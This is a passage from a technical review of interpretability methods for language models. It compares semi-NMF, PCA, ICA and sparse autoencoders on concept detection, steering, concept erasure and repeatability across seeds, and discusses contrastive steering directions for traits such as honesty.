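After the second step, each component contains about 92 neurons in Gemma and 143 in Llama. In GPT-2 Small, which has only 3,072 neurons per layer, each component contains 5% of them, or about 154.

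This method limits how many neurons each component can use. Unlike an SAE, which limits how many latents each token can use, it can give a token non-zero coefficients on all the components. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) had earlier used semi-NMF with an L1 penalty on the coefficients instead, and no limit on the directions.

As in the earlier example with two parts, limiting the entries in each direction helps rule out skewed directions that would fit the data equally well. But neurons that belong to no component are then always reconstructed as zero, and the guarantee that the error never rises no longer applies.

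In the paper's appendix, the coefficients start as random numbers between 0 and 1, and the directions as random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The main text swaps the two, which can't be right because it would make about half of the coefficients negative. Starting from k-means gave similar average scores on Llama and needed 1,484 iterations on average instead of 3,325, but the different starts may have found different components.

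Multiplying a component by the MLP's output matrix gives its direction in the residual stream, which is the sum of its neurons' output vectors weighted by the component's entries. Each component therefore has one vector that describes which neurons are active together and another that describes what they add to the residual stream.

The coefficients show which tokens each component responds to. In Llama's first layer, one component had its highest coefficients on "resonate" and its variants. Another, in layer 23, responded to historical records, and its top examples were about stone carvings and forgotten texts in archives.

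### Concept detection

The first test was whether a component responds to new text that fits its label. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label from the component's strongest examples. For each label, the researchers generated five sentences that expressed the concept and five that did not.

They then measured the cosine similarity between the component and the MLP activation at every token, and kept the highest value in each sentence. The score is

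log(average for concept sentences / average for neutral sentences)

For example, averages of 0.3 and 0.1 give a score of 1.1 with natural logarithms. A score of zero means the component doesn't distinguish the two groups.

With 100 components per layer, more than 75% scored above zero across the layers and models. A direction unrelated to its label would do so about half the time, so this is clearly better than chance. But a positive score can still be small, so the average score is more informative. In Llama it was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12, 2.35 in layer 18 and 0.48 in the last layer. An average of 2.99 corresponds to a typical ratio of about 20, and 0.48 to only 1.6. Increasing the number of components usually raised the scores, but in layer 12 of Gemma it lowered them.

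Shafran and colleagues compared these components with public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, from Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 collection. They also compared them with small SAEs they trained on the same MLP activations as semi-NMF, with the same number of directions. Semi-NMF scored about as well as the public SAEs, sometimes better, and higher than the small ones.

The scores are hard to compare closely because they depend on a ratio. Average similarities of 0.10 and 0.01 give a score of 2.3, while 0.6 and 0.3 give 0.7, even though the second gap is wider. A component with only 1% of the neurons may have a similarity close to zero with most unrelated tokens, which makes a high ratio easier to reach. The public SAEs' directions are also in the MLP output space, where typical similarities may differ.

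The labels also differed in quality. The public SAEs' labels came from Neuronpedia, which bases them on much more varied text. Semi-NMF's labels came from short, clean sentences that a language model had written to illustrate a concept, much like the sentences in the test. The researchers suggest that the coefficients gave semi-NMF an advantage by making it easy to see which examples belonged to each component.

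### Steering

The second test was whether amplifying a component changes what the model writes. The researchers amplified one component while the model continued the prompt "I think that".

Steering with the same multiple of two directions can have very different effects, so they set the strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering. They scaled each component to reach each of seven target divergences, in both its original and opposite directions. They generated eight completions for each of these 14 settings, or 112 per component.

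GPT-4o-mini, using prompts from the steering benchmark AxBench, rated each completion from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 on fluency. The researchers combined the two ratings with a harmonic mean, which is zero if either rating is zero, and kept the best result among the 14 settings.

The table shows the average combined score of 100 components in five layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with different shares of neurons kept in each component.

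| Layer | 1% kept | 5% kept | 10% kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 23 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 31 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

These scores are low on a scale that goes up to 2. With perfect fluency, a combined score of 0.45 would mean a concept score of only about 0.25. Some components steered much better than average and others hardly at all, with a standard deviation of 0.32 in layer 23. Changes to the first layer can express the concept quite strongly, but that layer scored worst because the changes affect every later layer and often make the text incoherent.

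Keeping only 1% of the neurons gave the best steering score in every layer. For concept detection, keeping 10% scored slightly higher than 1% in four of the six layers tested, although the paper calls 1% the best setting there too. Keeping fewer neurons therefore seems to help steering more than concept detection.

The researchers compared semi-NMF with the same two kinds of SAE and with difference-in-means. Difference-in-means takes the average representation of sentences with a concept and subtracts the average of sentences without it, so someone has to choose the concept in advance. They used 72 sentences of each kind. They report that semi-NMF beat the SAEs in every layer tested in both Llama and Gemma, and often matched or beat difference-in-means. They plot the score distributions but don't list the averages.

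They suggest that difference-in-means picks up unrelated patterns that happen to be common in its positive sentences, especially in early layers, where each token's representation still depends mostly on the token itself. Semi-NMF can put those patterns in other components.

For the steering labels in later layers, the researchers instead multiplied each direction by the model's final output matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a label from the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. If a direction favours words about music, its label will be something like "music", and the test checks whether adding the direction makes the model write about music. This is a weak test near the end of the model, where few layers are left to change the effect. Each component kept its input-based label in the detection test, so it could do well in both tests under two different labels.

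### Neurons shared by the days of the week

Semi-NMF returns a list of neurons for each component, so researchers can check which neurons related components share. Shafran and colleagues did this with 200 generated sentences about units of time. The components for the seven days shared many of their strongest neurons with each other and few with other components. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the weekdays, which formed their own group.

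The team then tested what these neurons do in GPT-2 Large. With the same prompt, "I think that", they amplified either the neurons shared by all seven days or those specific to one day, and measured the change in each day's logit, the score that the model turns into a probability.

Amplifying the shared neurons raised the logit of every day of the week, by between 4.7 (Sunday) and 6.0 (Friday). A rise of 5.5 multiplies a day's probability by about 250 relative to a word whose logit doesn't change. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day had a different effect.

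| Neurons amplified | Change for that day | Average for the other six | Range for the other six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday's | +2.0 | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday's | +0.5 | −2.7 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday's | +2.5 | −3.1 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday's | +4.5 | −0.6 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday's | +1.3 | −2.4 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday's | +2.4 | −0.3 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday's | +2.6 | −1.2 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

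Each group of neurons raised its own day and lowered nearly all the others. Tuesday's neurons barely raised "Tuesday" but separated it from the other days by lowering them. The only two exceptions were neighbouring days: Thursday's neurons raised "Wednesday" by 0.6, and Saturday's raised "Sunday" by 0.7.

This is the paper's best evidence that the components reflect something the model uses. The researchers fitted them without labelling the sentences by day, and the effect on each day name is specific. But the table covers only the seven day names, so it doesn't show whether the shared neurons also raise the model's scores for words such as "morning" or "January". The researchers also chose the set of words, and they tested only that set, in a small model.

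The result also bears on whether individual neurons have a single function. A neuron shared by all the days could have the single function of promoting day names, and one that raises "Tuesday" while lowering the other days could also count as having one function. Semi-NMF also shows which neurons act together, whether or not each can be labelled on its own.

### Factorizing the components again

To look for such groups more systematically, Shafran and colleagues applied semi-NMF to its own output. They first fitted 400 components to the activations, then approximated those 400 directions with 200 new ones, and repeated the process to get 100 and then 50. Each reduction forces similar components to merge. A final round of gradient descent adjusted all the levels together.

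In GPT-2 Small, on the time sentences, components for single days merged into broader ones for the middle or end of the week, and then into one for days in general. A "weekend" component responded to "Saturday", "Sunday" and "weekend".

SAEs show the reverse pattern, in which one latent from a smaller SAE often splits into several more specific ones in a larger SAE. Shafran and colleagues argue that this splitting may reflect how the model builds specific concepts from shared groups of neurons, rather than an effect of SAE training, which is the usual worry.

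They tested the hierarchy on 873 generated sentences about 50 everyday nouns and related concepts, such as a car and its tires. They fitted 500 components, merged them into 200, and identified each broad "parent" and its more specific "children". They then amplified each parent and child in turn on 20 prompts and recorded the 50 tokens that rose most for a parent and the ten that rose most for each child. Coverage is the share of the children's tokens that also appear in the parent's list.

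| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 2 2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parents tested | 93 | 67 |
| Coverage | 46% | 37% |
| Coverage with unrelated components as children | 5% | 0% |

The evidence doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion that the hierarchy is a property of the model and not an artifact of the method. The least-squares step makes each parent a weighted sum of the components below it, and a sum of several directions tends to raise many of the same tokens as the original directions, even if those are unrelated. Comparing a parent with unrelated children doesn't rule this out. A better control would add a few randomly chosen components and measure how well that artificial parent covers them.

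The children's lists of promoted tokens hardly overlapped, with a diversity score of 0.99 out of 1. The researchers take this to mean that each child specializes. But unrelated components scored 1.00, so the measure can't distinguish specialized children from unrelated components.

### Weaknesses in the comparison with SAEs

The small SAEs are the only ones trained on the same data as semi-NMF, but they are a weak baseline. Each had 100 latents and was trained on only 200 sentences, whereas SAEs normally have thousands of latents and train on billions of tokens. The researchers trained 252 of them with different settings and evaluated 2,520 checkpoints. Weak sparsity penalties made the latents active on too many tokens, and strong ones left many latents dead. On Gemma this problem was so bad that the researchers ignored sparsity when choosing the final SAEs. They say that the small setting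 made training unstable and that better tuning might improve the results.

Some of this difficulty comes from the MLP activations. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues also found many dead latents in SAEs trained on MLP activations, except in early layers. When an SAE had twice as many latents as neurons, sometimes fewer than half of the latents were active enough to evaluate. Still, it is fair to conclude from the small SAEs that semi-NMF is easier to fit on very little data. A larger sample could shrink or reverse its lead.

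The public SAEs had plenty of training data, but the researchers drew 100 latents at random from dictionaries with many thousands. A typical latent may respond to something rare that is hard to express after "I think that", whereas semi-NMF's 100 components have to account for the main patterns in text about 20 concepts. Someone steering towards a concept would search the SAE for the best latent, which could do much better than a random one. With semi-NMF, they could use only the concepts that the 100 components happen to contain.

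Each method also steered towards its own concepts, so a method that tends to find easier concepts will score higher without being better at steering. For example, making a model use a particular word may be much easier than making it write about historical documentation. Difference-in-means was trained on the concepts that semi-NMF and the SAEs had found, but in later layers it too received a new label based on its own output direction. Testing every method on the same list of concepts would remove this problem, though an unsupervised method may not have a direction for every concept on the list.

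Keeping the best of 14 settings raises all the scores. If every setting were equally good, the best score would exceed the average by about 1.7 standard errors by chance. Methods with more variable results gain more, which could change the ranking. Choosing the strength on some completions and scoring it on others would remove this bias. The researchers also don't report a score for random directions, so it is hard to know how much of an average such as 0.31 comes from picking the best result.

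The comparison includes neither PCA nor ICA. The earlier comparison by Cunningham and colleagues dealt mainly with the residual stream and gave ICA far fewer examples than the SAEs, so it is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on the same few thousand MLP activations. PCA can do well in causal tests. *From Directions to Regions* lists scores from a benchmark that tests whether editing selected directions changes one specific part of a model's answer. For a place's continent, country or language, PCA came within four points of SAEs on both Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, PCA scored 13 points higher than SAEs on Gemma and 9 points higher on Llama.

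The steering test doesn't include PCA, ICA or plain k-means, so it isn't clear whether the non-negative coefficients are responsible for semi-NMF's results. The training text may matter more. It contains ten clean examples of each of 20 concepts, so almost any method that groups similar activations could find many of the same concepts.

### Larger dictionaries

The detection and steering tests used at most 400 components, and Shafran and colleagues list larger numbers as an open question. Barez and colleagues, who include Shafran and Geva, write in their survey that semi-NMF is competitive with SAEs in small evaluations but that large systematic comparisons are still limited.

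*DUNE* (2026) fits semi-NMF with eight times as many components as dimensions and an L1 penalty to make the coefficients sparse. One obstacle was GPU memory, which limited the fit to 400,000 tokens. That is far more text than 200 sentences, but thousands of times less than public SAEs are trained on.

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Geiger, Geva and other colleagues moved to a larger scale with a different method, fitting mixtures of factor analyzers to 100 million residual stream activations, with up to 32,000 regions. In a similar steering test, moving an activation towards the centre of a region worked better than adding an SAE latent in most settings. The median score was about twice as high on Gemma and a third higher on Llama, except at Llama's layer 8. Increasing the number of regions from 1,000 to 32,000 did not consistently improve the scores. The test didn't include semi-NMF,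 so it doesn't show whether semi-NMF would still outperform SAEs at larger dictionary sizes.

### Erasing a concept from a model

In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (June 2026), Suslik, Shafran and Geva tested semi-NMF on a more practical task, removing knowledge of 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and baseball, from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each concept, they took 300 Wikipedia sentences about it and 300 unrelated ones, and fitted 100 components per layer for Gemma or 200 for Llama.

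They kept components whose average coefficient was at least twice as high on the concept's tokens as on neutral ones, then had a language model check the labels. One component in Gemma's layer 1 had top tokens including "Ministry", "Sorting" and "owls", which the language model identified as Harry Potter terms. To erase the concept, they removed the selected components' directions from the weights of the neurons involved.

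They compared this with CRISP, which uses SAE latents to decide what to suppress and then fine-tunes the model, and RMU, which fine-tunes the model to move its representations of the concept towards random vectors. After each erasure, they also retrained the model on related text that didn't contain the answers, to see whether the knowledge came back. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about five of the concepts, where guessing would score 25%.

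| Method | Gemma, erased | Gemma, retrained | Llama, erased | Llama, retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-NMF | 48% | 54% | 45% | 54% |
| CRISP (SAE) | 39% | 63% | 33% | 74% |
| RMU | 45% | 59% | 23% | 68% |

Semi-NMF erased less at first, but the models regained much less accuracy afterwards. On Llama, accuracy rose by 9 points with semi-NMF and by 42 with CRISP. Semi-NMF reduced Gemma's general knowledge more. Across all 18 concepts, Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 54.2% to 48.4% with semi-NMF and to 52.6% with CRISP. On Llama, the two methods' MMLU scores were less than a point apart.

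Suslik and colleagues suggest that the semi-NMF method resists retraining because it changes selected weights directly, whereas CRISP and RMU use fine-tuning. The resistance may therefore not come from the factorization. PISCES, another SAE method, also edits weights directly. On eight concepts, it left more knowledge than semi-NMF when tested with multiple-choice questions (61% accuracy against 45% on Gemma, and 52% against 38% on Llama), but did less damage to related topics. PISCES was designed to stop a model from generating answers, and it left less knowledge than semi-NMF when tested with open-ended questions.

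Suslik and colleagues also compared SAEs with a matrix factorization on a small fixed dataset, the models' token embeddings. The factorization, part of a method called EMBER, is related to semi-NMF, but its coefficients can have either sign. For each component, it keeps only the 1% of tokens with the largest coefficients. Their erasure score, from 0 to 1, combines how much the model forgot with how well it kept its other knowledge and fluency. The factorization scored 0.72 on Gemma, compared with 0.41 for an SAE trained on the same embeddings. On Llama the scores were 0.79 and 0.25, and an SAE four times as large did no better.

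This supports the idea that direct factorization has an advantage when data are scarce, since an SAE has to learn an encoder that works for any input, while a factorization only has to find coefficients for the tokens in the table. The coefficients here could be negative, so the advantage doesn't depend on the non-negative constraint. Doubling the number of components from the default lowered the factorization's score from 0.62 to 0.52 on Gemma and from 0.85 to 0.57 on Llama, mainly because it erased less of the concept.

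## Testing whether components are interpretable and repeatable

The common view that PCA and ICA find less interpretable directions than SAEs comes largely from one experiment, published by Cunningham and colleagues in 2023. They used the automated interpretability scores of Bills and colleagues, which measure how well a language model's description of a component predicts its activity. Later work has questioned the experiment's ICA baseline and this kind of score. It has also shown that a component can score well and still not reappear when researchers rerun the method.

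### Scoring a description by its predictions

Cunningham and colleagues took 50,000 passages of web text, each 64 tokens long, and recorded a component's coefficient at every token on a scale from 0 to 10. The scoring had three steps:

1. GPT-4 read five of the 20 passages with the highest coefficients and wrote a short description of what the component responds to.
2. GPT-3.5 read the description and ten other passages, five with high coefficients and five random ones, and predicted the coefficient at each token.
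3. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual coefficients over those 640 tokens.

A perfect description scores 1 and a useless one about 0. Most descriptions score well below 1. Those for the first five latents of an SAE on layer 1 of Pythia-70M averaged 0.31. The description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

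Mixing high-scoring passages with random ones can make a vague description look good. Suppose a component's coefficient varies evenly between 6 and 10 in passages full of numbers and is zero everywhere else. A model that predicts 8 for every token in those passages and 0 elsewhere gets a correlation of 0.97, although it predicts none of the variation within a passage.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore also computed scores on random passages alone. All the scores were much lower, but the SAEs still outscored the other methods, especially in the early layers. This version has the opposite weakness, because 640 random tokens rarely include a strong example of a rare feature, which probably hurts SAEs most.

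### The comparison on Pythia-70M

The main test compared SAEs with PCA, ICA, random directions and the original coordinates. It scored 150 directions per method in each layer of Pythia-70M's residual stream. The SAEs had 1,024 latents, twice the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

In the early layers, the SAE latents scored far higher than all the alternatives. ICA, the best of them, matched the SAE in layer 4. In layer 5, the last layer, the SAE was barely ahead.

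SAEs may actually work less well in late layers, but the scoring is also less suited to those layers. Late directions are often easier to understand by their effect on the output, and the describing model is given only the input. For instance, one layer-5 latent responds to text inside parentheses, and the tokens it promotes most are all forms of the closing parenthesis. A list of the passages that activate it most wouldn't show which tokens it promotes.

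An SAE latent's negative offset removes weak activity that a PCA or ICA component keeps, which also gives the latent an advantage unrelated to its direction. To check whether this explained the gap, the team allowed only K PCA or ICA components to be active on each token, where K was the average number of active latents in an SAE. This closed only a small part of the gap.

Having more directions than dimensions doesn't explain the 2023 result either. SAEs with half as many latents as dimensions scored about as well per latent for interpretability as larger ones, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The 2023 result is therefore evidence that sparse training helps make directions interpretable, but not evidence for superposition.

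### Swapping a name in Pythia-410M

Cunningham and colleagues also compared SAEs with PCA in a causal test on the indirect object identification task. A model reads "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and should continue with "Bob". If the first sentence mentions Vanessa instead of Bob, the model should continue with "Vanessa".

The researchers ran Pythia-410M on the Vanessa version and saved the code at every token. They then ran it on the Bob version and changed some of the coefficients to their saved values:

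x′ = x + Σ (z′ⱼ − zⱼ)dⱼ

Here zⱼ is a coefficient from the Bob version, z′ⱼ is the matching one from the Vanessa version, and the sum covers only the components chosen for editing. For each method separately, a search algorithm chose these components one at a time, according to how much each edit reduced the KL divergence between the model's predictions and those for the Vanessa version, averaged over 50 examples.

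In layer 11, SAE latents needed fewer edits than principal components to reach a given distance, and the total change to the activations was smaller. An SAE trained without a sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage.

PCA does better if the number of edits doesn't matter. Editing all its components reproduces the activation from the Vanessa version exactly, so the predictions match. An SAE can't do this because its reconstruction error from the Bob version stays in the activation. The sparsest SAEs had the largest remaining distance from the Vanessa version.

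Sparse autoencoders need fewer edits partly because their latents are sparse. Two sentences that differ in one name share most of their active latents, while the coefficient of nearly every principal component changes at least slightly. This helps anyone who wants to trace or edit a behavior with few changes, but it doesn't show that the latents are the units the model computes with. The test also didn't include ICA.

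### The weak ICA baseline

Liu and Han argue that the 2023 comparison underestimated ICA because it used an unoptimized FastICA program from the scikit-learn library. In that comparison, Cunningham and colleagues trained the SAEs on 5 to 50 million residual stream activations and fitted PCA to just as many, but they stopped at about 4 million for ICA because it converged slowly.

Convergence is a more serious concern than the smaller sample. FastICA often fails to converge on unnormalized activations, so some of the 2023 components may not have converged. The sample size was probably not the main handicap, because Pythia-70M has only 512 dimensions, and Liu and Han later fitted 768 components to GPT-2 Small with one million activations.

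Better ICA fits might therefore narrow the gap in the early layers. Liu and Han didn't repeat the automated scoring, so the size of any change is unknown. The doubts about the ICA fits don't apply to PCA, which used the full data and doesn't need to converge.

### PCA in SAEBench

*SAEBench* repeated the comparison with PCA on a larger model and used a simpler score. GPT-4o mini describes a latent, then predicts which of 14 new passages activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. Gemma Scope's SAEs scored significantly higher than PCA, MLP neurons and the original residual stream coordinates.

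Ten of the 14 passages are random, and a sparse latent is inactive in most random text. A judge that always answered "no" would therefore score about 0.71, which may be why a random replacement for an SAE could still reach 0.69 in Chanin's tests. A yes-or-no question also suits SAEs better than PCA, because someone has to choose how large a principal component's value must be to count as active.

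Another of the benchmark's controls casts doubt on the score. It compared SAEs with about 16,000 latents trained on activations from Pythia-1B and from an untrained copy with random weights. The SAEs for the trained model were only slightly more interpretable, and both sets scored far above the original coordinates. Since the untrained copy has learned nothing, much of what makes a latent interpretable must come from patterns in the text that random weights preserve.

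Sparse probing, which doesn't rely on descriptions, showed a clearer difference between SAEs and PCA. On Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with about 65,000 latents beat PCA at detecting labelled concepts, and their lead grew substantially as the classifier went from using one latent to five. Some of that lead comes from the SAEs having 28 times as many directions. But Liu and Han found that ICA also beat PCA in this test with the same number of directions as PCA, so choosing directions by variance alone seems to be a weakness of PCA.

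### Customers and satellite images

Two papers from November 2026 compare the methods on embeddings from outside language modelling. In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) knew which components the methods should recover because they built the data themselves. They defined 75 customer types, such as "dog lover" and "new parent", and had a language model write purchase histories for 100,000 invented customers, each combining two to six types. They then averaged the embeddings of each customer's purchases and projected the result to between 16 and 128 dimensions.

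PCA recovered at most 9% of the types at any size, because its perpendicular axes can't match overlapping types. An SAE with 300 latents recovered most of them at every size. FastICA came closest to the SAE overall. With 48 or more dimensions, FastICA's codes matched the customers' true mixtures better than the SAE's did, but fewer of its directions were close to a true type.

ICA's components could also be purer. With 128 dimensions, the researchers took the best component for each customer type and looked at the customers it ranked highest. With FastICA, an average of 75% of those customers belonged to the type, compared with 53% for an SAE after merging its near-duplicate latents. Kozaczuk and colleagues point out that the invented types were independent, which is what ICA assumes.

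When they replaced the averages with embeddings from a small transformer trained on the purchase histories, FastICA's recovery fell from 95% to 59%, while the SAE still found 73 of the 75 types. This case is more relevant to language models, but the customers were still sparse mixtures by design, which favours SAEs too.

The satellite study by Benson and colleagues shows that sparsity alone can produce a good interpretability score. They counted how many of 20 land-cover groups, such as water or cropland, each direction could help to detect. A typical principal component was associated with nine groups, while 88% of the latents in a Matryoshka SAE were associated with at most one. However, that 88% includes the 80% of latents that matched no group, and only 8% matched exactly one.

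An SAE with fixed random decoder directions did just as well, with 89% of its latents matching at most one group. A latent that is zero on most pixels must be active on at least 30% of a group's pixels to count as a match. The average latent was active on only 1.6% of all pixels, so almost any sparse code would look specific by this measure. As with Korznikov and colleagues' random baselines for language models, the score is weak evidence that the SAE has learned the right directions.

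### Running PCA, ICA and semi-NMF again

To test repeatability, the researcher fits the method again with a different random start or a different sample of text, and checks whether each component has a close match in the second fit. This test doesn't require descriptions of the components.

PCA has no random start, so on the same activations it returns the same components apart from their signs. A new sample changes them a little, especially where neighbouring eigenvalues are close. Suppose the activations are Gaussian with 768 dimensions and the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k. With a million independent tokens, the 10th component will typically be about 1 degree from its true direction and the 100th about 10 degrees. By the 500th, neighbouring components mix so much that the individual axes mean little. Real activations have heavier tails than a Gaussian, which makes the errors larger.

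PCA's axes can be stable without being meaningful. PCA would return equally stable axes for pure Gaussian noise if the noise's variance differed enough between directions. The axes are also stable only within one kind of text, since Peng and colleagues found little overlap between the components of different text collections.

FastICA can reach different solutions from different random starts, as Li and colleagues found in repeated runs on word vectors. Even a converged fit is therefore worth repeating from a new start, which takes only a few extra minutes. Semi-NMF fits should be repeated too, because their results also depend on the starting point.

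### SAE latents across random seeds

Repeatability has received far more attention for SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

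Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used a looser rule. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and compared only decoder directions. They counted a latent as found again if its cosine similarity with any latent in the other SAE was at least 0.7. The table shows how many latents reappeared in these studies and in SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained on Gemini text embeddings.

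| Study | Activations | Latents | Found with another seed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | 32,768 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 32,768 | 54% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 4,096 | 87% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 512 | 92% |

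SAEs with larger dictionaries have many more repeatable latents, but these make up a smaller share of the total. In the last three rows, the number of repeated latents rises from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856 as the dictionary grows.

The figures in the table vary partly because they use different definitions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average of each latent's best cosine similarity, the share of latents whose best match exceeds 0.7, and the share that exceed 0.7 and whose encoder and decoder pairings also agree. These measures can differ widely. If every latent had a best match of 0.65, the first would be 0.65 and the other two would be zero.

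Repeatability depends at least as much on the training settings. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap between seeds, while more active latents per token reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more repeatable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that after a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. More active latents normally reduce reconstruction error, so someone who chose between these SAEs by error alone could easily pick the one with almost no stable latents. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability alongside reconstruction loss.

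Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, but the same study on neighbor crowding predicted which latents were stable from six statistics of a single SAE. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the prediction ranked them correctly 87% of the time, compared with 61% using only how often each latent was active.

Public SAEs can also look more consistent than they are. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind researchers told them every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Similarities between latents in the SAEs of neighbouring layers may therefore be partly due to the shared seed.

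### Readable latents that a refit does not find

Latents that do not reappear across seeds are often still interpretable. In one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, a latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description picked out the right passages 87% of the time, but the latent paired with it in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Latents that appeared in more seeds had better descriptions on average, but a latent with a good description did not always reappear.

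An interpretable latent shows that a direction in the activations correlates with a describable pattern in text. Many directions will do this, because an activation contains a great deal of information about the text. The stronger claim that the model itself treats the pattern as a unit requires a reason to prefer this direction over the alternatives. If a second SAE reconstructs the same activations about as well without this direction, reconstruction and sparsity don't provide that reason, and the direction may be there only because of the first SAE's random initialization.

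A latent that appears in only one training run could still represent a real feature. An SAE has a limited number of latents, so two runs might each learn a different subset of the true features. This may explain some of the unrepeated latents, but it can't explain most of them unless there are very many true features. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. A latent with a 50% chance of appearing in each run would be missing from all eight only 0.4% of the time.

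Gerasimov and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that different SAEs find the same subspace but divide it along different axes, as PCA does when two eigenvalues are equal. They found that the unstable latents of different SAEs covered much the same subspace, even though the individual directions didn't match. The subspace is large, with an effective rank of about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so knowing it doesn't narrow down the individual features much.

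The unstable latents also mattered less to the model. They were active less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one when comparing their effects. Removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Their descriptions also more often referred to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

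One remedy is to keep the latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed duplicates, and initialized a new SAE of the same size with those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Even latents that recur need a causal test to show that the model uses them.

The same instability makes the absence of a latent weaker evidence that the model doesn't represent a concept. If one SAE has no latent for the concept, an SAE trained with another seed might have one.

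## Extracting a steering direction from contrastive pairs with PCA

PCA, ICA, semi-NMF and SAEs find directions that people must then interpret. Someone who starts with a trait, such as honesty or refusal, can look for its direction using contrastive pairs. Each pair consists of two inputs that differ only in whether they have the trait, such as the same request with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to lie. Subtracting one input's activation from the other's should mostly cancel the topic and wording they share and leave the trait.

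Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compare four ways to turn the pairs into one direction:

- the mean of the differences
- the first principal component of the differences
- the first principal component of all the activations pooled together
- the weights of a linear probe, which is a classifier trained to tell the two kinds of activation apart.

The mean of the differences equals the difference-in-means vector, so it doesn't depend on which inputs are paired. Pairing matters for PCA on the differences, because shared content cancels only within a matched pair. Running PCA on the pooled activations instead is usually worse, because variation in topic stays in the data and the trait contributes only a quarter as much variance. The trait's variance is smaller because each activation is half a difference away from the overall average.

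### Two procedures

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, made the PCA approach popular. To find a direction for honesty, they put true statements after one of two instructions, to pretend to be an honest person or a dishonest one. They then took these steps:

1. Record the activations at each token of the statement under both instructions.
2. Subtract one from the other, and reverse the order of subtraction for every other pair.
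3. Rescale the differences and run PCA on them.
4. Keep the first component, and use the labels to decide which end is honest.

For a concept such as happiness, Zou and colleagues instead asked the model to consider the amount of happiness in a scenario, and read the activation at the last token. They paired the scenarios at random, without labels. If half the scenarios are happy, only half the random pairs contain a contrast, but they found that random pairing often works well enough.

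Adding the resulting honesty vectors to Llama 2 13B Chat raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 35.9% to 42.4%. Recomputing the difference between an honest and a dishonest prompt for every input took more than three times the compute but raised accuracy to 54.0%, so a single fixed direction misses much of the improvement the pair of prompts can produce.

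*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses the mean instead. Each pair is a multiple-choice question followed by "A" in one version and "B" in the other, where one letter matches the behavior and the other its opposite. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages the activation differences at the answer letter, then adds a multiple of the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector raised the average probability of the answer that accepts being changed or corrected from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45.

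### When the first component misses the trait

PCA can go wrong with CAA's format. Suppose the trait shifts every activation by 1 along a first axis, with a noise variance of 0.25, and the letters "A" and "B" differ by 2 along a second axis. If the matching answer is "A" in half the questions, the letter adds 2 to half the differences and −2 to the rest.

The mean difference is (1, 0), which points along the trait axis. The letter cancels out of the mean but leaves a variance of 4 along the second axis. PCA without centring ranks directions by their average squared value, which is the squared mean plus the variance. This value is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 along the trait axis and 4 along the letter axis, so the first component points along the letter axis.

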